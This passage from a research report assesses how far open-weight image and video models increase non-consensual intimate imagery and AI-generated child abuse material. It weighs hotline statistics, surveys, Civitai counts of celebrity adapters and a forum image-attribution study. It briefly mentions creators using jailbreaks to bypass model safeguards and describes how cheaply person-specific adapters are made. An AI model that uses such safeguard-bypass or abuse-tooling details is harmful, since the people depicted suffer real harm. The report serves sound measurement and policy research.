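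Marketing and payment are harder to separate from the models. The services that Lakatos studied offered free trials, paid influencers, let customers sign in with their social media accounts, and took money through PayPal, Stripe and cryptocurrency. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* (Patane, 2026), a follow-up for Graphika, describes profit as central to the industry. Operators could have marketed the 2020 generation of software in the same way, in which case some of the growth would have happened without Stable Diffusion. But free trials make business sense only when each image costs very little to produce and is good enough that people will pay for more. If open-weight models made that possible, the customers gained through advertising count as part of the uplift from those models.

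The Telegram bot shows that an automated service could reach a large audience with the older software. The before-and-after comparison depends on whether such services could have kept growing with crude images. Monthly traffic figures for the same services from 2021 onwards, and the date each one switched to an open-weight generator, would help answer this, but Lakatos provides neither.

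## Incident records, hotline reports and surveys

Unlike counts of website visits and forum threads, incident databases and hotlines record specific events, and surveys ask people what happened to them. But a record can help estimate uplift only if it also indicates what kind of tool made the image, and very few do.

### Databases built from news stories

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms involving AI. Anyone can submit a news story or other account, and editors group the accounts of one event into a single incident. They list the alleged developer and deployer of the system, which is some of the information an uplift study needs. But newspaper stories about fake nudes at schools often don't name the software, and the editors can't add details that nobody has reported.

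The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, builds the entries in its incident monitor from news stories and uses AI to write the summaries and classify the events. One entry, *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes*, covers a test by the research group AI Forensics, in which seven of nine image-editing tools produced fake nudes even though the researchers didn't try to get round their safeguards. The classification lists the industry, the groups affected, the type of harm and the system's task, in this case "content generation". It has no category for the model or for whether its weights are open, so someone counting entries by category couldn't separate this one, about models on a hosting site, from one about a closed chatbot.

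This entry also records a test, not an attack on a particular person. Another entry might cover one student who made images of 40 classmates, and each entry would count as one event. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the monitor to chart "content generation" events over time, but that category covers both sexual images and other AI-generated content. The count could rise because scams increased or because editors became more interested in the subject.

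### US reports: from 4,700 to 1.5 million

The most widely quoted figures come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline. US technology companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline once they become aware of it. The same software can be used to make both this material and NCII, and researchers often cite the CyberTipline in discussions of both.

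The CyberTipline counts reports rather than images or victims. It received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Only about 170,000 came from the public, and five companies sent more than three quarters of the total.

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Kamachee and colleagues cite the 1,325 per cent increase from 2023 to 2024 as part of a surge in personalised NCII after Stable Diffusion's release. They add in a footnote that the reports also cover other kinds of exploitation involving AI, such as guides to grooming.

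Changes in reporting may account for much of that increase. NCMEC added an option to flag files as AI-generated only in October 2023, so companies had it for less than three months of the first year. NCMEC (2025) counted 6,835 reports in the first half of 2024, so about 60,000 of that year's 67,000 came in the second half. Misuse could have grown that abruptly, but the jump could also have come from one large company starting to send reports in bulk.

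Amazon may account for part of the increase. It told Engadget that it set up a new reporting channel in 2024, which it uses for material that its software finds while scanning data for AI projects (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). The account behind this channel, Amazon AI Services, filed 30,759 reports in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. If all of them carried the generative AI label, they would make up 46 per cent of the 67,000. The remaining 36,000 or so would still be nearly eight times the 2023 figure, so Amazon is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

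The effect of scanning is much clearer in 2025. Amazon AI Services sent about 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, says journalists and politicians took the figures for the first half of that year as evidence of a flood of AI-generated images. Amazon later told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Its software compared images from the public web with a database of known abuse images so that it could remove matches before training a model.

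Amazon reviewed its 1,098,047 reports and found that 99.6 per cent were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest, and also told the US Senate this in April 2026.

Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* gives a similar count by Childlight, a child safety institute, and notes that many of these reports don't establish what role AI played. NCMEC divides the reports as follows.

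| What the report concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A user applying AI to an existing abuse file, with no text prompt in the report | Over 145,000 |
| Some connection to AI, but too little information to say what | Over 133,000 |
| A user uploading a file and a text prompt in an attempt to generate material | Over 30,000 |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
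| A user generating or possessing AI-generated material | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |

These categories add up to about 330,000, so they leave some reports out. NCMEC combines three of them into a figure of 182,000 reports about offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated material. This figure is more useful than 1.5 million, but comparing it with 2023 or 2024 would require the same breakdown for those years.

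Even a perfect breakdown would give a distorted picture of the tools, because a company can report only what it sees. OpenAI, which runs closed services, sent 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, second only to Amazon. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home appears in the CyberTipline only if they later post or store the result on a service that detects it, or if another person reports them. The reports therefore probably understate the role of open models relative to closed ones.

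### A 26,362 per cent rise from 13 videos

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts assess suspected child abuse imagery and work to have it removed. They examine material that the public reports and also search for it themselves. In IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), the charity announced that photorealistic AI videos had increased by 26,362 per cent between 2024 and 2025. It had found 13 in the first year and 3,440 in the second:

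(3,440 − 13) ÷ 13 = 263.62, or 26,362 per cent

The IWF later revised the second count to 3,443, so Mai and colleagues cite a rise of 26,385 per cent. The three extra videos added 23 percentage points, but the starting count affects the percentage far more. If analysts had come across another 13 videos in 2024, the rise would have been about 13,000 per cent.

The increase from 13 videos in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025 is too large to be explained by a few missed videos in 2024. But the percentage increase is a poor guide to the size of the problem. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports a total of 63,682 criminal videos in 2025, of which about 5% were AI-generated.

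The number of AI-generated still images, unlike videos, fell by roughly a third, from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. These figures come from subtracting the videos from the totals in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, which gives 15,036 AI-generated images and videos over the two years, 8,029 of them from 2025.

| IWF count | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
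| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | |
| AI still images | About 7,000 | About 4,600 | 6,310 |
| AI images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | |

The 2026 figure comes from *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026), which compares it with a slightly lower count of 4,512 for 2025. By either 2025 count, analysts found more still images in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. But the 2026 figure looks less like a sudden surge when compared with the 7,000 for 2024.

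Someone writing about 2025 could therefore use the same records to report a rise of 26,362 per cent in videos, 154 per cent in reports or 14 per cent in all AI items, or a fall of about a third in still images. These figures don't measure the number of victims, because the same child may appear in many images.

The IWF acknowledges that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It also suggests that the release of several open-source video models in 2025 may have contributed to the increase, and that people who used to make still images may have moved to video. Its analysts have noticed this, but the charity doesn't record it systematically.

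If the analysts are right, some of the new videos replaced still images that the same people would otherwise have made. The videos may well do more damage than the images, but the uplift would still be smaller than the video count implies. Closed video generators also improved during this period. The analysts' impression that offenders quickly adopted the open ones is useful evidence about which tools are popular, but it doesn't show how many offenders would have found another way without them.

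### Reports from the people in the images

Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, lets people under 18 in the UK report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the young person believed the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Analysts took action on 268 of the 2026 reports and 221 of the 2025 reports, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*.

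These numbers are much smaller than the CyberTipline's, but each one represents a young person who sought help. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the number of actioned reports will more than double in a year. Some of the increase could come from greater awareness, since teenagers who have heard of nudification apps may be quicker to suspect that a picture is fake or to learn where to report it. The figures also combine AI with other kinds of image editing, such as Photoshop, and don't distinguish open models from closed ones.

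Services that help platforms find and block copies of images collect less information about how the images were made. NCMEC's Take It Down, which covers images of people who were under 18 at the time, calculates a short code, called a hash, from each file's contents. Participating platforms use the list of hashes to find copies. The service received over 130,000 submissions in 2025, concerning more than 273,000 images and videos, but NCMEC's total doesn't separate real photographs from fakes.

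StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL operates, offers adults a similar service. The software calculates the hash on the person's own device, and the image never leaves it. This protects the person's privacy, but it also prevents staff from inspecting the file for signs of AI. The person needs a copy of the image, so the service can't count people who have only heard that a fake exists. A helpline worker could ask a caller who made the image and how, although the caller often won't know.

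### Surveys of adults and teenagers

Surveys can reach people who never contact a hotline. For the largest international one, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) questioned over 16,000 people in ten countries about what the survey called "deepfake pornography". Of these, 2.2 per cent said they had been victims and 1.8 per cent said they had engaged in such behaviour themselves.

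The first figure amounts to about 350 people, an average of 35 per country, which is too few for fine comparisons between countries. It could be too low, because people can't report images they have never learned about, or too high, because a few careless or joking answers can noticeably inflate an estimate of something this rare. The survey predates the open editing models of 2025, so it can't show how common the experience is now, but a repeat survey with the same wording could use it as a baseline.

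Survey figures for teenagers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Thorn, a US child safety nonprofit, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About 6 per cent said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and about one in eight said they personally knew a victim. For *In Deep Trouble* (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, asked high school students a broader question, and 15 per cent said they knew of an AI-generated intimate image of somebody connected with their school.

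These figures are compatible because hundreds of students can know about the same image. In a school of 1,000, a single victim could lead most students to answer yes to the broadest question. Only the 6 per cent figure estimates how many young people are victims, and it counts only those who know about the images. Smaller studies of schools add detail but no better estimate of prevalence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one in which 17 US educators described growing concern about such images.

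About 2 per cent of Thorn's sample, some 24 people, said they had made a deepfake nude of somebody else. Most of them said they had downloaded an app for this from their phone's app store. This is one of the few survey results about tools, and it suggests that teenagers tend to use packaged services. But users may not know which model an app runs, so their answers can't show whether the model had open weights.

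### What people who make the images use

The people who make the images know more. *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) reports interviews with 28 people who create sexual content with AI, held between April and August 2025 and averaging 73 minutes. The study covered sexual content in general, most of it fictional, and recruited only from communities with rules against NCII. Three participants still disclosed that they had made NCII, and a fourth mentioned a friend who had.

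The three participants had targeted people they knew, celebrities and strangers. Between them they used nudification services, face swapping, fine-tuned models and jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards. The overview of participants' equipment lists a different usual set-up for each. One misused a company's general-purpose systems, another combined a specialised sexual-content service with a custom set-up on rented computers, and the third ran a custom set-up at home.

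They said their motives were sexual gratification, boredom, status in a community and payment. None of these requires an open-weight model, so people with these motives might use other tools instead. But a person who wants status among hobbyists, or who sells images to order, may value the control that a custom set-up provides.

In the wider sample, 16 of the 22 participants who made images used custom set-ups, typically combining a generator with adapters and sometimes finishing the picture in Photoshop. The other six used only ready-made systems. Participants said they came to the hobby through niche sexual interests, artistic projects, curiosity about the technology or irritation with the filters on mainstream products. One would expect those irritated by the filters to choose open models.

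Six participants who wrote stories or role-played in text had moved from specialised services to misusing general-purpose commercial models, and two of them had run their own models in between. A person who has an open model may still prefer a closed one if it performs better and they can get past its safeguards. These cases involved text, where commercial models have been far ahead, so they aren't direct evidence about images. But they make it harder to assume that people who use open models would stop if they lost them.

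Mink and colleagues warn that their participants were probably more active and skilled than most creators, and that some may have hidden involvement in NCII. One of the three who disclosed involvement retracted this after a question about personal boundaries. Three people recruited this way can show that makers combine open and closed tools, but not how common each combination is. A teenager who downloads an app once would probably not appear in a community of dedicated hobbyists.

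### Two fields that would help

Hotlines and surveys have recorded a good deal of harm, but they rarely link it to a type of model. Two additions to the records would make them much more useful for estimating uplift.

An incident record should state which tool made the image and the evidence for that. A short list of options would be enough: a closed general-purpose service, a packaged nudification service, a model run by the person who made the image, or unknown. Where possible, the record should also name the model behind a packaged service. Mai and colleagues observe that people who share AI images seldom disclose how they made them, but investigators can sometimes learn more from a seized device. For example, some models watermark their images, and finding a watermarked image on the same device as the software could help show that the owner made it.

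It would also help to know what else the maker had tried or had available. If police find that a man asked two closed services to undress a photo of a colleague, was refused by both, and then downloaded an open model, his case is much better evidence of uplift than that of someone who had a working account with a closed service and used an open model because it was free. Neither case proves what the maker would have done without the open model, but a few hundred such histories would give researchers a basis for estimating how often makers would have used another tool instead, which they currently have to guess.

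Adding a box to a reporting form won't be enough. The CyberTipline's existing "Generative AI" box can mean that a user made an image, that someone typed a request for one, or that a company found old material in its training data. Pfefferkorn urged NCMEC to replace it with more specific options. NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of modernising the system over several years, but that companies would still decide how much to disclose. Companies have a poor record of disclosure so far. Between 2023 and 2025, they flagged just over 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000.

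Police forces, schools and helplines are better placed to find out which tool was used, since they can speak to the people involved. But the cases where the tool is identified would be unrepresentative, because closed services keep logs, while a careful person working offline leaves little evidence. Hotlines and police could reduce this bias by thoroughly investigating a few hundred randomly chosen cases, including those where the tool is hard to identify.

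## Counts of person-specific models on hosting sites

Hotline staff can seldom tell which tool made an image, but hosting sites list the tools publicly. Until Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, anyone could search the site for an actress's name, find an adapter trained on her photos and see how often it had been downloaded. Researchers have counted these files several times and found many. It is much harder to estimate from these counts how many people have been harmed, because users can download a file and make the images on their own computers.

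### How many models, and of whom

Hawkins and colleagues made the most detailed count. They collected the records of every Civitai model that its maker had tagged "celebrity", up to December 2024. There were 34,439 of these models, and users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. About 80 per cent were LoRA adapters. The average model had about 430 downloads, but the 100 most popular averaged over 14,000 each and accounted for almost a tenth of all the downloads.

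Of those 100 models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Film and television performers appeared in 46, musicians in 25, pornography performers in 14 and internet personalities in 13.

Makers used the word "celebrity" loosely. Over 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and several hundred more had tags for YouTube, Twitch or TikTok. One woman with a model on the site had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same research, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, makers based many of the models of less prominent people on social media profiles.

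Hawkins and colleagues also labelled a smaller set by hand, since makers' tags can be wrong or missing. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in the name, left out those with few downloads, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. They counted 2,083 models depicting identifiable people, although their figures for the two model families add up to 2,081. Of these, 96 per cent depicted women. Civitai hosted all but 197 of the models, and the rest were on Hugging Face. None of the model pages the researchers examined mentioned the consent of the person depicted.

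Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, analysed the records of 40.6 million images and 231,252 models on Civitai as of January 2025. They used the site's "person of interest" flag, which marks models of real people, rather than the "celebrity" tag. The flag applied to 33,804 adapters, or 15 per cent of those on the site. This is close to the figure from Hawkins and colleagues because the two studies counted largely the same files, so adding the figures would count most of them twice.

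An earlier study, *Open-Source-AI-Generated Images* (2024), covered all 87,042 models on Civitai in December 2023, of which the site had labelled 13,516 as depicting real people. That number grew two and a half times over the next 13 months. The whole site grew about as fast, so models of real people made up roughly 15 per cent of it at both dates, despite a jump in uploads of celebrity models after Flux was released in August 2024.

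The newest count is far lower. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosting sites for models that their makers advertised for purposes the sites prohibit or restrict. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947 such models, including 935 for producing the likeness of a real person.

| Study | Sites | Data up to | What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-Source-AI-Generated Images* | Civitai | December 2023 | Models the site labelled as depicting real people | 13,516 |
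| Hawkins and colleagues, full count | Civitai | December 2024 | Models their makers tagged "celebrity" | 34,439 |
| Hawkins and colleagues, hand-labelled set | Civitai and Hugging Face | December 2024 | More popular Stable Diffusion and Flux models of identifiable people | 2,083 |
| Wagner and Cetinic | Civitai | January 2025 | Adapters flagged as depicting a real person | 33,804 |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight sites | May 2026 | Models advertised for real-person likenesses | 935 |

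The last row does not show a fall of 97 per cent, because the difference reflects the search method as well as Civitai's ban. Wang and colleagues searched for about ten keywords per type of harm, and a model named only after an actress might not match any of them. They describe their results as a lower bound. However, they also counted each version of a model, and each copy on another site, separately, which inflates the number.

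The number of people depicted is even less certain than the number of models. In an early version of their paper, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the model files, used one language model to identify the people, and counted 16,078. For the revised version, they used three language models and kept a person only if at least two agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender. This cut the count to 8,243.

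The stricter method removes mistakes, but it probably also removes people who aren't famous. A language model that can identify a film star from a name and a few tags is unlikely to identify a student who shares a name with hundreds of other people, and the researchers instructed the models to answer "unknown" when in doubt. Wagner and Cetinic acknowledge that they could recognise only people with a public record. Actors were the most common group among the 8,243, and performers in pornography were the second most common group among the women.

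### Who makes them and who orders them

The celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted came from 2,804 users. One user had uploaded 975 models, while 1,397 users had uploaded only one each. The remaining users, about half, had supplied 96 per cent of the total.

Supply on MrDeepFakes was similarly concentrated, but its main uploaders posted finished videos, while uploaders on Civitai posted models for making pictures. A few hundred active hobbyists could therefore supply models to a very large number of people who had never trained one.

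Makers say they need only about 20 photos, 15 minutes and a high-end consumer graphics card to create a model. They earned little on Civitai, where users could tip them in the site's virtual currency. Tips for all the celebrity models totaled roughly $1,500. Some makers may have earned more elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found many links from model pages to outside sites that take payment, and one developer who sold an adapter-training service. However, their study covered harmful models of every kind.

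Civitai also let users offer payment for something they wanted others to make. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected all 4,847 public requests posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Most asked for an adapter instead of a finished image. The researchers used a language model to find requests that seemed to concern a real person, and one of them checked each result. They confirmed 323, including 289 for women and 31 for men. Actors and actresses were again by far the largest group.

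Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, meaning that at least one example image was rated as containing partial nudity or stronger material. The true number could be higher because the language model refused to process very explicit images. For requests that included them, the researchers gave it only the title and description, so they could have missed a request with an explicit picture of a real woman if the text didn't name her.

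The most active fifth of requesters posted 56 per cent of the requests for real people, a somewhat higher concentration than for other requests. Across all requests, payments averaged $6.00 for sexual or otherwise adult material and $5.30 for the rest. Some requesters also discussed paying outside the system, so these figures are minimums. They are still far below the average of $87.50 for a custom video on MrDeepFakes, and for most of these requests the buyer received a tool that could keep producing images.

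The paid requests are the most direct evidence of demand on hosting sites, because each requester wanted something enough to offer money for it. But there were only 323 requests, compared with 34,439 models, most of which makers apparently uploaded without being paid. Civitai prohibited requests for real people in August 2024, so some requesters may have gone elsewhere or described what they wanted less openly.

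### Few of the models have a sexual label

Hawkins and colleagues found the tag "nude" on 77 of the 34,439 celebrity models, or 0.2 per cent, and a tag for adult content on 46. One might expect more such tags if people used these models mainly for NCII. The tag "sexy" was much more common, at 14.5 per cent, but a maker could choose that word for a picture of an actress in an evening dress.

Most use of models of real people may not be sexual. People may want to put an actor in a science fiction scene or make fan art of a singer. The images that users posted back to Civitai give some support for this. *Open-Source-AI-Generated Images* linked 149,227 images to models of real people and grouped many of them by the person's occupation. The share that the site had labelled as unsuitable for work ranged from about 3 per cent for actors to 19 per cent for performers in pornography, with actresses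 at about 10 per cent. Users also combined models of real people with models that the site had labelled as sexual slightly less often than chance would predict.

The other interpretation is that people hid sexual uses because the site prohibited them. Civitai allowed models of real people at the time but barred sexual images of them. A maker could keep an adapter online by illustrating it with innocuous pictures, whereas labeling it as sexual risked its removal. Users had the same reason not to post sexual images they had made. Under either interpretation, one would expect a low share of such images on a site that deletes them.

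Several details suggest that at least some makers concealed a sexual purpose. Hawkins and colleagues found 2,975 models with a tag identifying the subject as a performer in pornography, nearly 9 per cent of the total. Many people who downloaded these models probably wanted sexual images, though some may have wanted ordinary portraits. The women have published sexual images of themselves, but that doesn't mean they agreed to generated ones. In a few descriptions, the maker also mentioned training the model on explicit photos. In others, the maker referred to pornography only to discourage it, so counting the word would exaggerate the problem.

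Tags are also a poor guide to what a model depicts. Only 20 per cent of the celebrity models were tagged "female", though the hand-labelled set suggests that well over 90 per cent depicted women. Some makers probably used "woman" instead, or left the tag out because the name made the gender obvious. If makers omit the subject's gender this often, the rarity of the "nude" tag is weak evidence about how many models depict nudity, even if no maker is trying to deceive.

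Broader searches tend to overcount. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms that people use as coded references to abusive material and found over 29,000 models. One of the terms was "realistic", which would also match many harmless models. The researchers acknowledge that a term alone doesn't confirm what a model is for.

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) points out that labels matter less than how easily Civitai's users could combine a model of a real person with a separate sexual model. A downloader can use an adapter for abuse even if its maker truthfully described it as a portrait tool. Labels don't reliably identify sexual models either. In the December 2023 data, 37 per cent of the images with adult content came from models that the site hadn't labelled as adult.

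Counts of person-specific models leave out general sexual models, which are also part of the supply. One of the 30 most popular adapters in Wagner and Cetinic's data referred to nudification in its name and had 363,060 downloads, more than 800 times the average for a celebrity model. The adapter isn't tied to any one person, so its users could have been making images of anybody, though some probably wanted more realistic bodies for fictional characters.

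Both interpretations could be partly right, since most of the images could be fan art while millions are still NCII. None of these studies measured what downloaders made. Hawkins and colleagues say that nobody could obtain statistics on NCII from these sites.

The training data could provide a better clue than the tags. Many adapter files contain the captions their makers used to describe the training photos. Wagner and Cetinic read these captions for about 11,000 of Civitai's most popular models and found at least one sexual term in about half of the models. They don't give a separate share for models of real people, which would show how often makers of those models trained on sexual pictures. However, an adapter trained only on portraits could still be combined with another model to make sexual images of the person.

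### What 15 million downloads could mean

The site's counter goes up by one each time someone downloads a file. That count is only loosely related to the number of people making images.

Some downloads don't represent a new user. The same person may download a file again after changing computers, or download each new version as it appears. Collectors download models they never use. Automated programs copy models in bulk, and other hosting sites do the same to enlarge their own collections. Wang and colleagues found that 41 per cent of the harmful models in their data were mirrored from elsewhere, and that two collections on Hugging Face held an identical set of almost 10,000 files. Researchers also add to the count. Wagner and Cetinic, for example, downloaded adapters to read the captions inside them.

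Other uses don't add to the count. If someone gets an adapter from a friend or a private chat group, the site where it first appeared doesn't record a download. A copy on another site has its own counter. An operator of a packaged service needs to download a model only once to offer it to thousands of customers. Wang and colleagues matched 3,930 entries in the catalogues of two commercial image services to harmful models on hosting sites. Customers could use these models without downloading anything, and the companies don't publish how often they do.

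The number of images made per download is also unknown. A user may make one picture and delete the adapter because the likeness is poor, or make thousands over several months. In December 2023, models of real people on Civitai had an average of 11 images posted to the site. A year later, the average celebrity model had about 430 downloads. The dates and definitions differ, but most of the images were never posted to the site unless the vast majority of downloaders made none.

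An invented calculation shows how little the download total constrains the amount of NCII:

sexual images = downloads × share of downloads used for sexual images × images per such download

If 2 per cent of the 14.9 million downloads led to five sexual images each, users made about 1.5 million such images. If 30 per cent of downloads led to 50 each, they made about 224 million. The second figure is 150 times the first, and the published data don't rule out either.

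Companies that run these models on their own servers could narrow the range considerably, because they can see what their customers request and receive. But these customers are willing to use a monitored service, so the companies' records would probably understate the share of sexual use among people who run the models on their own computers.

Comparing download counts within one site is safer than relying on the totals. Models of women received 98 per cent of the Civitai downloads in the hand-labelled set, and automated copying is unlikely to explain so large an imbalance. Comparing sites is harder because Civitai reports a model's lifetime downloads, while Hugging Face reports only those from the past month. Hawkins and colleagues warn that this difference may make Hugging Face look better than it should.

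### Famous women and everyone else

The counts show that many of these models were easily accessible by the end of 2024, that people wanted them, and that the people depicted were overwhelmingly women. The counts are also some evidence of uplift. Since adapters depend on open weights, hardly any of the 34,439 models would have existed if developers had offered only closed services.

Some sexual images made with these adapters may not count as uplift. Actresses and musicians, the subjects of 71 of the 100 most popular models, were also the main targets on MrDeepFakes. A man who wanted sexual images of a film star could already find them online or order them, and might have done so without the adapters. The adapters still gave him more control and far more images for less effort. But the models in these counts mostly depict the people for whom older tools worked best, so the share of images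 that users could have gotten another way is probably higher than average.

Counts of public models seldom include private individuals, though open-weight models may have made a larger difference to them because the older tools worked less well on them. A man who trains an adapter on photos of a colleague has little reason to upload it, since few strangers would want it and her name on the page could lead back to him. If he did upload it, it would probably get fewer than the 250 downloads that Hawkins and colleagues required for their hand-labelled Civitai set, and a language model wouldn't recognise her name.

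A few models and requests involve less famous people. Wang and colleagues found 16 models of particular online content creators that, according to their makers, were trained on the women's social media photos. Ghosh and colleagues found four paid requests in which the requester claimed to be the person depicted or that person's spouse. In one case, the requester made the claim only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. Nobody could check whether these claims were true or whether a depicted spouse had agreed.

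Such cases are too rare and too poorly documented to support an estimate. They show that people used the public sites to target less famous women, but not how often others did so in private. Even if a search of every hosting site finds no model of a particular woman, someone she knows may have made hundreds of images of her.

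## Tracing images found online to the models that made them

Download counts don't show what people did with a model, so researchers can also collect finished images and identify the model that made each one. Image generators leave slight statistical patterns in their pictures, and a classifier can learn to tell models apart by these patterns. Researchers can then estimate what share of the images came from open-weight models, but that share isn't the same as how much those models add to the total.

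### From 49,874 files to 24,105 items

Cui and colleagues tried to trace images to the models that made them on one board of an anonymous forum, where users request NCII. Between 27 January and 8 March 2026 they collected 3,661 threads containing 80,366 posts and 49,874 image and video files. Many of the images were jokes or ordinary photos attached to requests, so the researchers had to sort them.

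Cui and colleagues used a classifier to discard images with no sexual content. They ran the rest through a commercial detector from the company Hive, which scores how likely an image is to be AI-generated, and counted the 13,539 images that scored above 0.5. The detector often misses photos in which only the clothing has changed, so they trained their own classifier to find such edits among the images Hive's detector had classified as real, which added another 2,363. They counted all 8,203 videos without filtering them, after finding that over 98 per cent of a random sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content.

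13,539 + 2,363 + 8,203 = 24,105

None of these steps establishes that the person in the image exists, so a wholly generated picture of an invented woman would count as NCII of a private individual. Such pictures are probably a minority on a board for requests about real people, but the researchers don't estimate how many there were. The classifier for edited clothing made no mistakes in testing, but they tested it on only 42 images, which is too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent.

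### Celebrities and private individuals

Cui and colleagues tried to identify the person in each image by running it through Google's Gemini model twice, first to name the person from the face alone and then to check that answer against the whole picture. They counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on a single platform as a celebrity. By this definition, 55.8 per cent of the items showed people who weren't celebrities (53.5 per cent of images and 60.3 per cent of videos).

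The classifier was right about 88 of 100 images that the researchers had labelled by hand. If it misclassified 12 per cent of the whole collection, all in the same direction, the true share of private individuals could be as low as 44 per cent or as high as 68 per cent. Cui and colleagues added the second check because Gemini on its own often mistook strangers for celebrities. The remaining errors may be mostly in the other direction, with minor influencers counted as private individuals.

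Cui and colleagues contrast their 55.8 per cent with 4.7 per cent in earlier studies, but they give no source for the lower figure. The earlier studies they discuss used sources where private individuals would rarely appear. MrDeepFakes allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, and Hawkins and colleagues counted models that their makers had tagged "celebrity". The gap therefore reflects where researchers looked as well as any change in whom people target.

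*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026), a study of another board on the same forum, found almost the opposite. It analysed 282,154 comments posted between June and November 2025 in a long-running series of threads about making NCII. The researchers' software labelled 6,098 posts as requests for celebrities and only 190 as requests for private individuals.

The studies' different methods explain some of this. For ethical reasons, Medeiros and colleagues read only the text, not the images. People can request pictures of a film star by typing her name, but for a colleague they are more likely to attach a photo and write a few words. The software counted 17,702 requests for images in all, so it didn't identify the target of most of them. Cui and colleagues examined the attached photos. They found 16,876 requests and classed 75 per cent as concerning private individuals.

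The boards also had different purposes. The threads that Medeiros and colleagues studied were mainly for people who made images and exchanged tools, whereas the later board was for people asking others to make images. The first community moved on 21 November 2025, apparently to the same board that Cui and colleagues sampled two months later. Because two studies of one forum differed this much within a few months, a comparison with MrDeepFakes is weak evidence about how targets changed over the years.

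The makers' preferences also affected the result, and a few makers with different tastes could have shifted the overall percentages noticeably. Cui and colleagues identified 61 named users who had each posted at least five items. Together they made about a fifth of the collection, and the most prolific made 780 items. Some opened threads with rules about whom they would depict, and one accepted only requests for private individuals. Others asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester.

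Even so, requests for more than 12,000 images of private individuals in 41 days are hard to dismiss as a labelling error. They are also technically plausible, since a single photo is now enough for an edit or a short video. Fifty people accounted for 38 per cent of the celebrity items. Cui and colleagues describe the private individuals as far more numerous, each appearing in only a few items that seldom left the original thread. A study of widely shared material would therefore miss most of them.

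These people may know the person who made or requested the images. In the University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026), Kevin Butler, who led the research behind *It Takes a Forum*, points to a strong link between NCII and domestic violence.

### Which models made the material

Hive's detector also returns a ranked list of models that might have made an image. Cui and colleagues assigned each wholly generated image to the model at the top of its list. For each video, they ran the detector on five random frames and chose the model ranked first for most of them. They left out the partly edited photos, whose source the detector can't reliably identify.

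The detector attributed 42.4 per cent of the wholly generated images to the Stable Diffusion family, which includes SDXL, and 15.3 per cent to Flux. The paper's abstract gives 42.7 per cent for Stable Diffusion, a difference of about 40 images. The detector attributed 66.5 per cent of the videos to Wan, Alibaba's family of video models, and 7.3 per cent to Tencent's Hunyuan.

Multiplying these shares by the number of items gives a rough breakdown of the whole collection.

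| Type of item | Stable Diffusion, Flux, Wan or Hunyuan | Other or unidentified models | No attribution attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly generated images | 7,800 | 5,700 | |
| Videos | 6,100 | 2,100 | |
| Partly edited photos | | | 2,400 |
| Share of all items | 58% | 33% | 10% |

If the detector is right, these four open families made at least 58 per cent of the material. The share for all open models could be considerably higher, because others may have made some of the remaining images and the edited photos. Closed services presumably made some of them too. Users shared links to general-purpose services such as Grok and Meta AI, though Cui and colleagues saw only a few cases of people bypassing such services' restrictions.

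SDXL made 36.4 per cent of the celebrity images but only 18.2 per cent of those showing private individuals. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the many SDXL adapters trained on particular celebrities. They found 864 sexual adapters for specific people among the models that users had linked to, and nearly all of these adapters depicted famous women.

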